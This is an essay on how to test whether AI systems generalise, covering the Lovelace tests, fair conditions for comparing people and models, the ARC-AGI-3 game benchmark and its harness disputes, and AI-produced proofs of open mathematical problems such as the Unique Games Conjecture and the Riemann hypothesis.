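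Changing a question's surface details is easy and often informative. In one test of common sense, a model must say who "they" are when councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Roitblat suspects that a model could answer such questions correctly through word associations, for example if "fear" appears more often near "councillors". A tester can check by asking about librarians who refuse a brass band a room because they hate noise. But succeeding after such a change doesn't prove that a model reasons as people do. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan (2026) reports that language models can make sense of "Jabberwocky" language, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and concludes that pattern matching is much less fragile than people assume.

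Mistakes can reveal more about how someone solves a problem than correct answers do. Two pupils may both get 70% in subtraction, one through careless slips and the other because he never learned to borrow. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends comparing error patterns and response times as well as accuracy. This is a good way to find out whether a model works as people do, but a model can be general without doing so, as Roitblat accepts.

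A system's method matters here because it helps testers predict which other tasks the system could do. Testers can also check this directly by trying many hidden tasks of different kinds. Success on each additional kind makes it less plausible that the system relies on a collection of narrow tricks, although no finite number of tests can prove that a system, or a person, will cope with everything. Roitblat allows that carefully constructed experiments could test whether a competence is general, so his objection is to careless inference from scores.

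Testers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook an ability that a model has. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but according to the paper, researchers who test language models almost always look only for the equivalent of cheating.

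### Output that the designers cannot explain

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that Turing's conversation test encouraged programmers to trick the judges. They proposed a test, named after Ada Lovelace, of whether a machine originates anything. A program passes if it produces some output by a process it can repeat, and its designer cannot explain how the program produced it.

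In the test that Bringsjord describes in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a program's designer tries to explain how it produced its output. The designer knows the program's architecture, stored knowledge and main functions, may freeze it and look inside, and can take up to a couple of years. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called BRUTUS, which produced the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." BRUTUS fails the test because Ferrucci had written the grammar for such comparisons and supplied "bleeding" as a suitably bizarre modifier.

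Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that nothing could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build a system could eventually explain its output. If the system learned from data, they could work out what data it must have had. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that generative models come closer to passing because no expert produces each output. This second view seems closer to the truth for today's large networks, since engineers can seldom trace how billions of parameters produced a particular paragraph.

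However, an output that nobody can explain is no evidence of transfer. A network that repeated an obscure sentence from its training text would pass the Lovelace Test as long as nobody found the sentence, and better tools for inspecting networks could later make the same network fail. Transfer can also occur when the output can be explained. Bringsjord imagines a theorem-proving program that settles a question mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The program fails the test because its designer can explain the proof from the axioms, the search algorithm and the rules of inference, even though the answer was new to everybody, including the designer.

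Riedl's revision drops the requirement about explanation. An evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The system's work must satisfy the constraints but needn't be better than an unskilled person's attempt, and a referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the system fails. The score is the average failure round across evaluators, so failures in rounds 4, 6 and 8 give a score of 6.

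This is closer to a test of transfer, because a sceptical evaluator can pick a combination that developers would never have thought of. But stories are very familiar to a system trained on human text, and an odd combination of familiar elements is only moderately new. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also notes that the revised test takes a lot of human labour.

### The same conditions for people and machines

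A comparison between people and machines needs at least five conditions.

| Condition | For a model | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Neither the model nor its developers have met them | Neither the person nor their teachers have met them |
| No preparation for the test | No training on that type of task | No coaching or practice |
| Matched aids | The same instructions, trial runs, notes and tools as the person | The same as the model |
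| A record of relevant experience | Training data, practice environments, built-in design | Schooling, work, games and hobbies |
| The same removals | For example, no memory folder | For example, no notebook |

Teachers belong in the table because they can prepare a pupil for a test, as developers prepare a model. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and a model may have had far more practice than that.

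Tests also often give people help that models don't get. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may receive instructions and practice trials while models answer the same questions without either. It also describes how a model that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format may still assign the correct continuation a higher probability. The unschooled children who did badly at card-sorting had a similar disadvantage, because the format was much less familiar to them than to British children. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris and Schulz, 2025) suggests borrowing methods from animal research, since tests designed for people can make other kinds of subjects look more or less clever than they are.

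A fair test also depends on which people the models are compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students. The original evidence that people could solve every ARC task came from three people with high IQs, and a task counted as solvable if any one of them solved it. That shows the tasks were possible, but it is little evidence of how well a typical adult would do.

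Removing scaffolding equally from a person and a model is harder than it seems, because taking away the same object can take away different functions. A person who loses her notebook still remembers the last hour, while a model whose harness keeps no record retains nothing from one call to the next. Testers should therefore match what the person and the model can still do, such as recalling earlier attempts. They can't remove pretraining or schooling, so the natural comparison is between a trained model and an educated person.

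Since nobody can compute *P* and *E*, testers have to publish the record of experience and let readers judge how much of it was relevant. They should also report the whole learning curve, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on the stopping point. Developers would have to disclose much more about training than they usually do. People's records would be incomplete too, since few adults could list every puzzle they have tried.

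### A sealed community

A sealed-community test would test whether AI systems can build up knowledge without a teacher, as humanity did, which even a perfectly matched comparison would not show. People would send no new text, corrections or instructions to a large group of AI systems with lasting memories, but could read everything the group produced. Afterwards, they would check whether the group had discovered truths absent from its training text, and whether later discoveries built on earlier ones. Without the second check, a few lucky finds by separate systems could be mistaken for a growing body of knowledge.

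The group must be sealed off from people but still have access to the rest of the world. Chollet discussed a smaller scheme in which a "teacher" program keeps inventing tasks for "student" programs. He thought the teacher would need an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, to keep the tasks new. A sealed group could do mathematics with very little from outside, but it would need a laboratory for chemistry. If people had to repair the equipment, their choices about what to repair could guide the research.

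It is also unclear what the group should be allowed to start with. Training the models on the human record would give them a head start over the first people, but without it they would probably be too weak to begin. A compromise would be to train them only on text from before a certain date and see whether they rediscover what came later. Their results would be easy to check, but a single misdated document could give away an answer, and the developers, who know the later discoveries, could steer the design towards them. Giving the sealed group a proof checker would add another human contribution, which early mathematicians did without.

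If a group of models failed the test, the result would be hard to interpret. Copies of one model may share the same weaknesses, and a group might stop because its training did not lead it to continue. Adding different kinds of model or a standing goal could solve these problems, but both are human contributions of the kind the test is meant to exclude. There is also no human control group. The deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language come closest, but they had food, a school building and a society around them. Testers would also have to decide how many months of computation correspond to a human generation, and no existing measure of experience gives them a way to convert one to the other.

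## Unfamiliar games with and without added software

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a fair test of transfer than the earlier grid puzzles. Its designers keep most of the games hidden from developers, and both people and models play without instructions. ARC Prize has also run several models with and without software that helps them remember. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November, but the model that reached 100% scores about 70% without that software, so people disagree about how much of the result is due to the model.

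### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a picture shown in the corner.

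The designers tried to limit the games to core knowledge, such as the expectations that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept the rest hidden. It tests companies' models on 55 of the hidden games, called the semi-private set, which could leak because the models run on the companies' own servers. The foundation guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work by different rules, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

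The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. Suppose two games each take a different 1,000-line program to solve. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too similar. This check catches a game that only changes the look of another, but it can't show that a game is unlike everything in a model's training data. The designers also required that, after the tutorial level, a player pressing keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

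### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a model needs. For each level it is

min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of moves that a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the model needed. Suppose people need 10 moves and a model needs 100. The ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives 0.01, so the model earns 1% for that level. In an official run it would actually earn nothing, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of moves, which here is 50. This hardly affects the totals, since a slower model could earn at most 4%.

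Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first to 5 for the last and add up to 15. A model that completes the first four levels at the human pace and fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%. A game's score is capped at 100%, but a model can reach that without matching people on every level, because being faster than people on one level can make up for being slower on another. The foundation's paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, although its formula allows 1.15², or about 132%.

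Only moves count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty. The foundation chose this measure because the number of moves shows how much experience of a game the player needed, and blind trial and error takes many moves. The move count is a rough stand-in for the *E* in Chollet's formula, but it leaves out *P*, everything the player knew beforehand.

### Why the designers barred special harnesses

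A harness built for these games could raise the score without making the model more general. As an extreme example, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made.

It also hired researchers to build harnesses that were meant to be general. They developed them on three public games and then tested them on the rest of the public set. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

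The first result shows that the model could read the grids and return legal moves, since it nearly solved the game with the right help. The second shows that the help did not carry over to every new game, even within the same benchmark. The foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses partly measure their designers' intelligence. Roitblat makes much the same complaint about AI in general.

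For official scores, the foundation therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would be available on the next turn. The foundation described this as testing without a harness, but a program still had to pass the grids to the model and carry its replies forward. That program was a minimal harness, and what it left out mattered a great deal.

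### From below 1% to 100%

At launch in March, Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and ARC Prize examined 160 of their games to find out why they did no better.

The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. By its fourth move in the paint game, Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotates the bucket, and by its sixth the key that pours paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the bucket before using the paint. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory, so the knowledge it had taken from human text hindered it. The Decoder comments that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake.

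Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation also reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. The reworded prompt is unlikely to explain the later increases because they are so large.

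| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These are ARC Prize's own scores, not the ones companies reported for the public games. The standard harness is the thin one, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. The recent figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that score must come from the adapter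 if the standard score was 81.2%.

The table shows that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Much of the coverage compared the two scores directly, which is misleading. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a large increase for two months.

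Most smaller models remain very weak at these games even when they do well on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. So success on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle, at least in the form models now encounter it, is a poor predictor of success on another.

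### Memory or scaffolding?

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. Sol reasons in private before it replies, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

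The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. People need around 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game, so a model that took as many moves could lose the start of the level from its record before reaching the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises the record when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. Reports that this put Sol ahead of Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, compared Sol's score on these games with Opus 5's score on a harder set.

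Given this finding, GPT-5.5 may have kept its Breakout theory partly because it no longer had access to its earlier reasons against it. The Duke harness, which the foundation used as an example of hand-made strategy, also let Opus 4.6 look up its own history, and this could account for some of the jump to 97.1%.

ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways on the semi-private games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also varied how much private reasoning the model did.

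| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but mattered a lot with the standard harness, where a little reasoning was worse than none. Perhaps a model that cannot reason in private has to put its thoughts in its reply, where the harness preserves them. The 96.7% run in the top row had little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

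Constantin goes too far in concluding from these numbers that the score came from the harness. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games, so the features alone cannot explain Astra's 99.9%. They also cannot explain why the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. We can conclude at most that Astra needs a working memory to show what it can do.

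People also need memory to play these games. Everyone who played them for ARC Prize could remember the last few minutes at every move, and nobody had to supply that memory. If the comparison is meant to match abilities rather than equipment, the adapter is closer to the conditions people had. The standard harness is like a test in which a person forgets every thought after making a move and can only leave notes, and most people would play much worse that way.

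The model's record is in some ways better than human memory, so the match isn't exact. It can contain the exact position of every coloured cell from twenty moves ago, which no person could recall. Engineers also designed the feature and trained the model to use it, so it is scaffolding in the broad sense, and this scaffolding does not fade. But the feature adds no knowledge of the games, since any stored thought, such as one about how a bucket rotates, came from the model itself.

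Chollet made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. These settings differ between companies, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

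Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. That would be a serious problem for ranking companies, but less so for judging one model, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has its own adapter, which nearly doubles its score. ARC Prize now reports results with and without adapters, but it still believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where the model must decide for itself what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, but it is different from the ability to learn a new game.

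### Practice on similar games

A company can still train a model on thousands of games of the same type as the hidden ones. The foundation has good reason to worry about this because it believes something similar happened to its earlier puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think must have trained on a lot of ARC material. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each colour has a number, and testers give models only the numbers. The prompt for Gemini did not mention ARC or explain the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation also describes how a company could go further by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden test puzzles would still be unlike anything the model had practised.

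The same method would work for games, because software can check whether a level has been completed. ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI or any other company did this before its score rose, and we can't tell from the scores. The foundation wants its official results to represent developer-aware generalization, but it cannot inspect how the models it tests were trained.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to win. The result could mean that Astra understands new games quickly, but it could also reflect practice on similar games. A person with that much practice would also need far fewer moves than beginners.

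The competition shows how much preparation can raise a system's score. A small network called StochasticGoose won a trial round in 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture and then explored as widely as it could. Leading language models scored below 1% on the full benchmark the following March, but the games were different, so the two results are only loosely comparable. By December 2026 the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, had reached 72.56%. Competitors build their systems for these games, and the winning ones can run offline, without using a leading company's model. A system can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-3 without Astra's wide range of skills.

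A score of 72.56% is still short of 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible system to score 100%, and Faisal reports that nobody has claimed the prize.

On the other hand, the companies' models improved at many other things over the same months, including mathematics and software, which training on coloured grids would not explain. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This evidence is limited, because the first Slay the Spire came out years earlier and players have written about it at length. Most likely, the models improved generally and also had some relevant practice. Without a record of that practice, nobody can say how much it contributed.

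### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and tested them in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had up to 30 minutes per game and got through about nine games per session. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, and they had no code, calculator or notepad.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed every level. A game could therefore count as solvable even if eight out of ten people failed it. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but some gap is to be expected because the human standard for a level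 comes only from the people who completed it.

The standard has also become easier to meet. The Decoder reported that at the launch in March, a model had to match the second-best of ten people to get full marks for a level. By April, the target was roughly the median among those who finished. Both choices are sensible, but "human level" on this benchmark now means the performance of a typical successful player, which many participants did not reach.

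Some conditions were well matched. Neither people nor models got instructions. People earned a cash bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took, and OpenAI says that models don't know how the scoring works either. People had a slight advantage by their ninth game because the previous eight would have taught them, for example, that the first level is always easy.

Much of the players' preparation, though, happened long before they arrived. Nearly all of them had presumably been to school for ten years or more, and many must have played video games. The designers removed letters and numbers but kept levels, an undo button and arrow-like controls. One game, ls20, also gives the player three lives. A lifelong gamer would recognise this at once, while someone who had never seen a screen might take a while to understand why the game had restarted. Nobody has tested these games on adults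 without schooling or screens, so the human baseline covers only educated people in a rich city. Astra's score likewise comes from a model trained on their civilization's text.

That makes the comparison fairly even in terms of culture, but much less even in cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet's early definition of intelligence counts experience rather than money or energy, so these costs don't lower Astra's score.

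### Aids that models build themselves

So far the extra help has come from engineers, but Astra also made some of its own. As it played, it invented a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes. In a game with extending arms of different colours, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the arms with colour numbers 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each control, or the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models use shorthand like this, but less precisely.

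It then tried Astra in a different harness, PRO-LONG, which adds a protected space where the model can run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began by writing a program to find routes. When it met enemies, it wrote a second program with the rules of combat, and later a third that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth compared these predictions with the patrols' actual movements. Nobody had written these tools for it, and they would have been useless in most other games.

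Roitblat claims that people supply the representation and leave the machine a routine search. The maze game is well structured for its designers, who know the goal and the effect of every move, but not for a player who knows neither. Astra had to turn it into a well-structured problem, with states, moves and a goal, before a search program could be any use. It did this itself, although Roitblat says only people do. People did supply the grid, the list of keys and a definite end to each level. ARC Prize acknowledges that these games are small worlds with fixed rules. Structuring one is very different from deciding what to do about climate change.

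ARC Prize counts the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had nothing similar. That is right for comparing the model with those testers. In deciding who deserves credit, however, it matters more that the model built the tools itself, with people supplying only the environment it worked in.

A few months earlier, engineers were still prescribing this way of working. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what it observes and use it to plan. They reported 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are for the public games, and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept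 the better result. Even so, a model that got 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness clearly could do far better when people told it how to approach the problem. People designed the method in Schema, and the model used it to work out each game's rules. In PRO-LONG, Astra seems to have supplied more of the method itself, although someone had still decided to let it run code.

The winner of the competition's paper prize in December falls in between. Alexis Fox, who also worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. People built the library, but the model decides what to look up. According to ARC Prize, the first interim prize, in June, went to a similar approach in which a small open model played by writing and running code.

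Other systems train the underlying model on their own attempts. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its program for a task, the main theme of 2025. One example is SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, which won second prize for papers that year. In SOAR, a language model searches for programs that solve ARC puzzles and is then trained on the record of its searches. ARC Prize reports that this raised an open model's score on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%, without any solutions or special programming language from people. The puzzles and the check for success still came from outside the system.

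By mid-2026 models were also doing part of the engineers' work on other models. Alberto recounts that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on its own. If so, Sol contributed to Luna's design and evaluation, and anyone making a list like Roitblat's would have to credit those contributions to Sol or to the people who trained it.

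## Open research problems and who frames them

Open research problems avoid a weakness of the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose designers knew how to win each one. Nobody yet knows the solution to an open problem, so designers cannot build it in, and a model's training text cannot contain it, even if that text includes everything ever written about the problem.

AI systems have solved many such problems since the spring of 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) dates the first historically significant AI proof to 20 May, when OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this the "Mathocalypse" in *Podcast about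 the Topic*. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in December OpenAI released a computer-checked disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

The October results came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 published problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (IBTimes Australia) reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the true success rate may be higher.

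The model had little help. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Nearly every paper began with one prompt to one agent. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". That instruction encourages persistence but contains no mathematics. A few weeks earlier, by Aaronson's account, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

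OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves. His objection affects how much credit the model deserves, not whether the theorems are true. A good hint could have saved the model a lot of work, but for the hardest of these problems, no one is known to have had the missing idea to give as a hint.

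### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b* (mod *p*), in which numbers wrap round after *p* as hours do after 12. Once you choose *x*, only one value of *y* works. If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because you can try each value for one variable and let the equations determine the others. If only 99% of them can hold, this method spreads mistakes, because nobody knows which equations to ignore. Khot conjectured that in this case, when *p* is large, satisfying even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If he is right, the best known approximations for many practical optimization problems are also the best possible.

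Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Attempts to prove it relied on error-correcting codes, which add so much redundancy to a message that a checker can detect a bad copy by reading very few positions. The Hadamard code for a ten-bit message lists whether each subset of the bits has an odd or even sum, which takes 1,024 entries. The long code lists the value of every yes-or-no function of the message, which takes 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. Attempts based on either code had stalled.

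OpenAI's model invented another code, which Moshkovitz calls "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, writes that the code is based on a tree and that Moshkovitz's lecture on the proof explains how it gets around the limitations of the two older codes. Moshkovitz's first reaction was to text her husband that it was "some alien craziness", and that she still thought a more natural code might work. The model also proved the main consequences of the conjecture without going through the conjecture itself.

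A code is a representation in the plainest sense, a way of writing something down that makes a certain operation possible. Specialists knew the existing codes well, including where they failed, but the model produced the new one.

OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean cannot check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to compare the two. Moshkovitz spent weeks on the proof with Khot himself and several other specialists, then lectured on it for three hours. The manuscript was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state clearly what the new code achieves, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

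Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. None of the three withdrawn results had a Lean proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 about the zeta function, a formula closely linked to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann expected all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, to have a real part of exactly ½. The answer determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

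OpenAI's October release included a partial result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Previously, the region known to be free of zeros narrowed higher up the complex plane. The result was one of the exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November after months of work with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. That proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had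 to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He could hardly have told Claude how to do something he did not yet understand. So by Turing's standard, under which teachers can claim credit only for what they communicated, Alpöge deserves credit for the approach and Claude for much of the last stage.

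The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* puts at about 175,000 files. Reading the draft at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years, so a computer check was the only practical way to establish that the argument works. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, said he did not think any human had been close to finding the argument, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). He also expects that simpler proofs exist.

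### The four-dimensional sphere

Topologists consider two spaces the same if a reversible, continuous map connects them. A stricter standard requires the map to be smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³, for example, is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so is not smooth there. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere by the first standard also matches it by the second.

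In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly. Trial and error alone could not establish such a counterexample because, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the proof has to rule out every possible smooth map, and there are infinitely many. The usual way to do this is to find an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs between the two spheres.

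The model did this in two ways. The main paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof uses a count of solutions to equations from physics. According to a public build of the Lean files, the checker accepted the proof with no missing steps. The formal theorem covers only the existence of a counterexample. Other results in the papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, rest on the written arguments.

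These proofs also build on work by people, including Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford. He sees new ideas in them, according to Pravda.ru's *Бесконечность спряталась в четырёх измерениях* (2026), which summarizes a report in Nature. We would expect a specialist to say roughly the same about a good paper by a colleague.

### A prediction that failed

Roitblat predicted that language models would not be able to solve insight problems that have no known answer, but this prediction has failed. The Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest counterexample. Specialists had spent years finding that the familiar representations were not enough, and the model produced one that worked. This result also refutes his premises that adjusting parameters cannot lead to a new representation and that a person has already published every insightful answer a model gives.

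The model was searching in a sense, but so are people when they have an insight, if Simon was right. The search cannot have been blind. If each step of a proof offered only ten plausible options, a proof of 1,000 steps would be one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and nothing could find it in three hours without a very good sense of which steps were promising. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples.

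Another reply is that these problems never needed insight. Aaronson expects some people to say that all 372 were glorified contest puzzles, or that all mathematics is just puzzle-solving. Roitblat could discount chess because a special-purpose program won at it, but this model is general and the problems came from most areas of mathematics.

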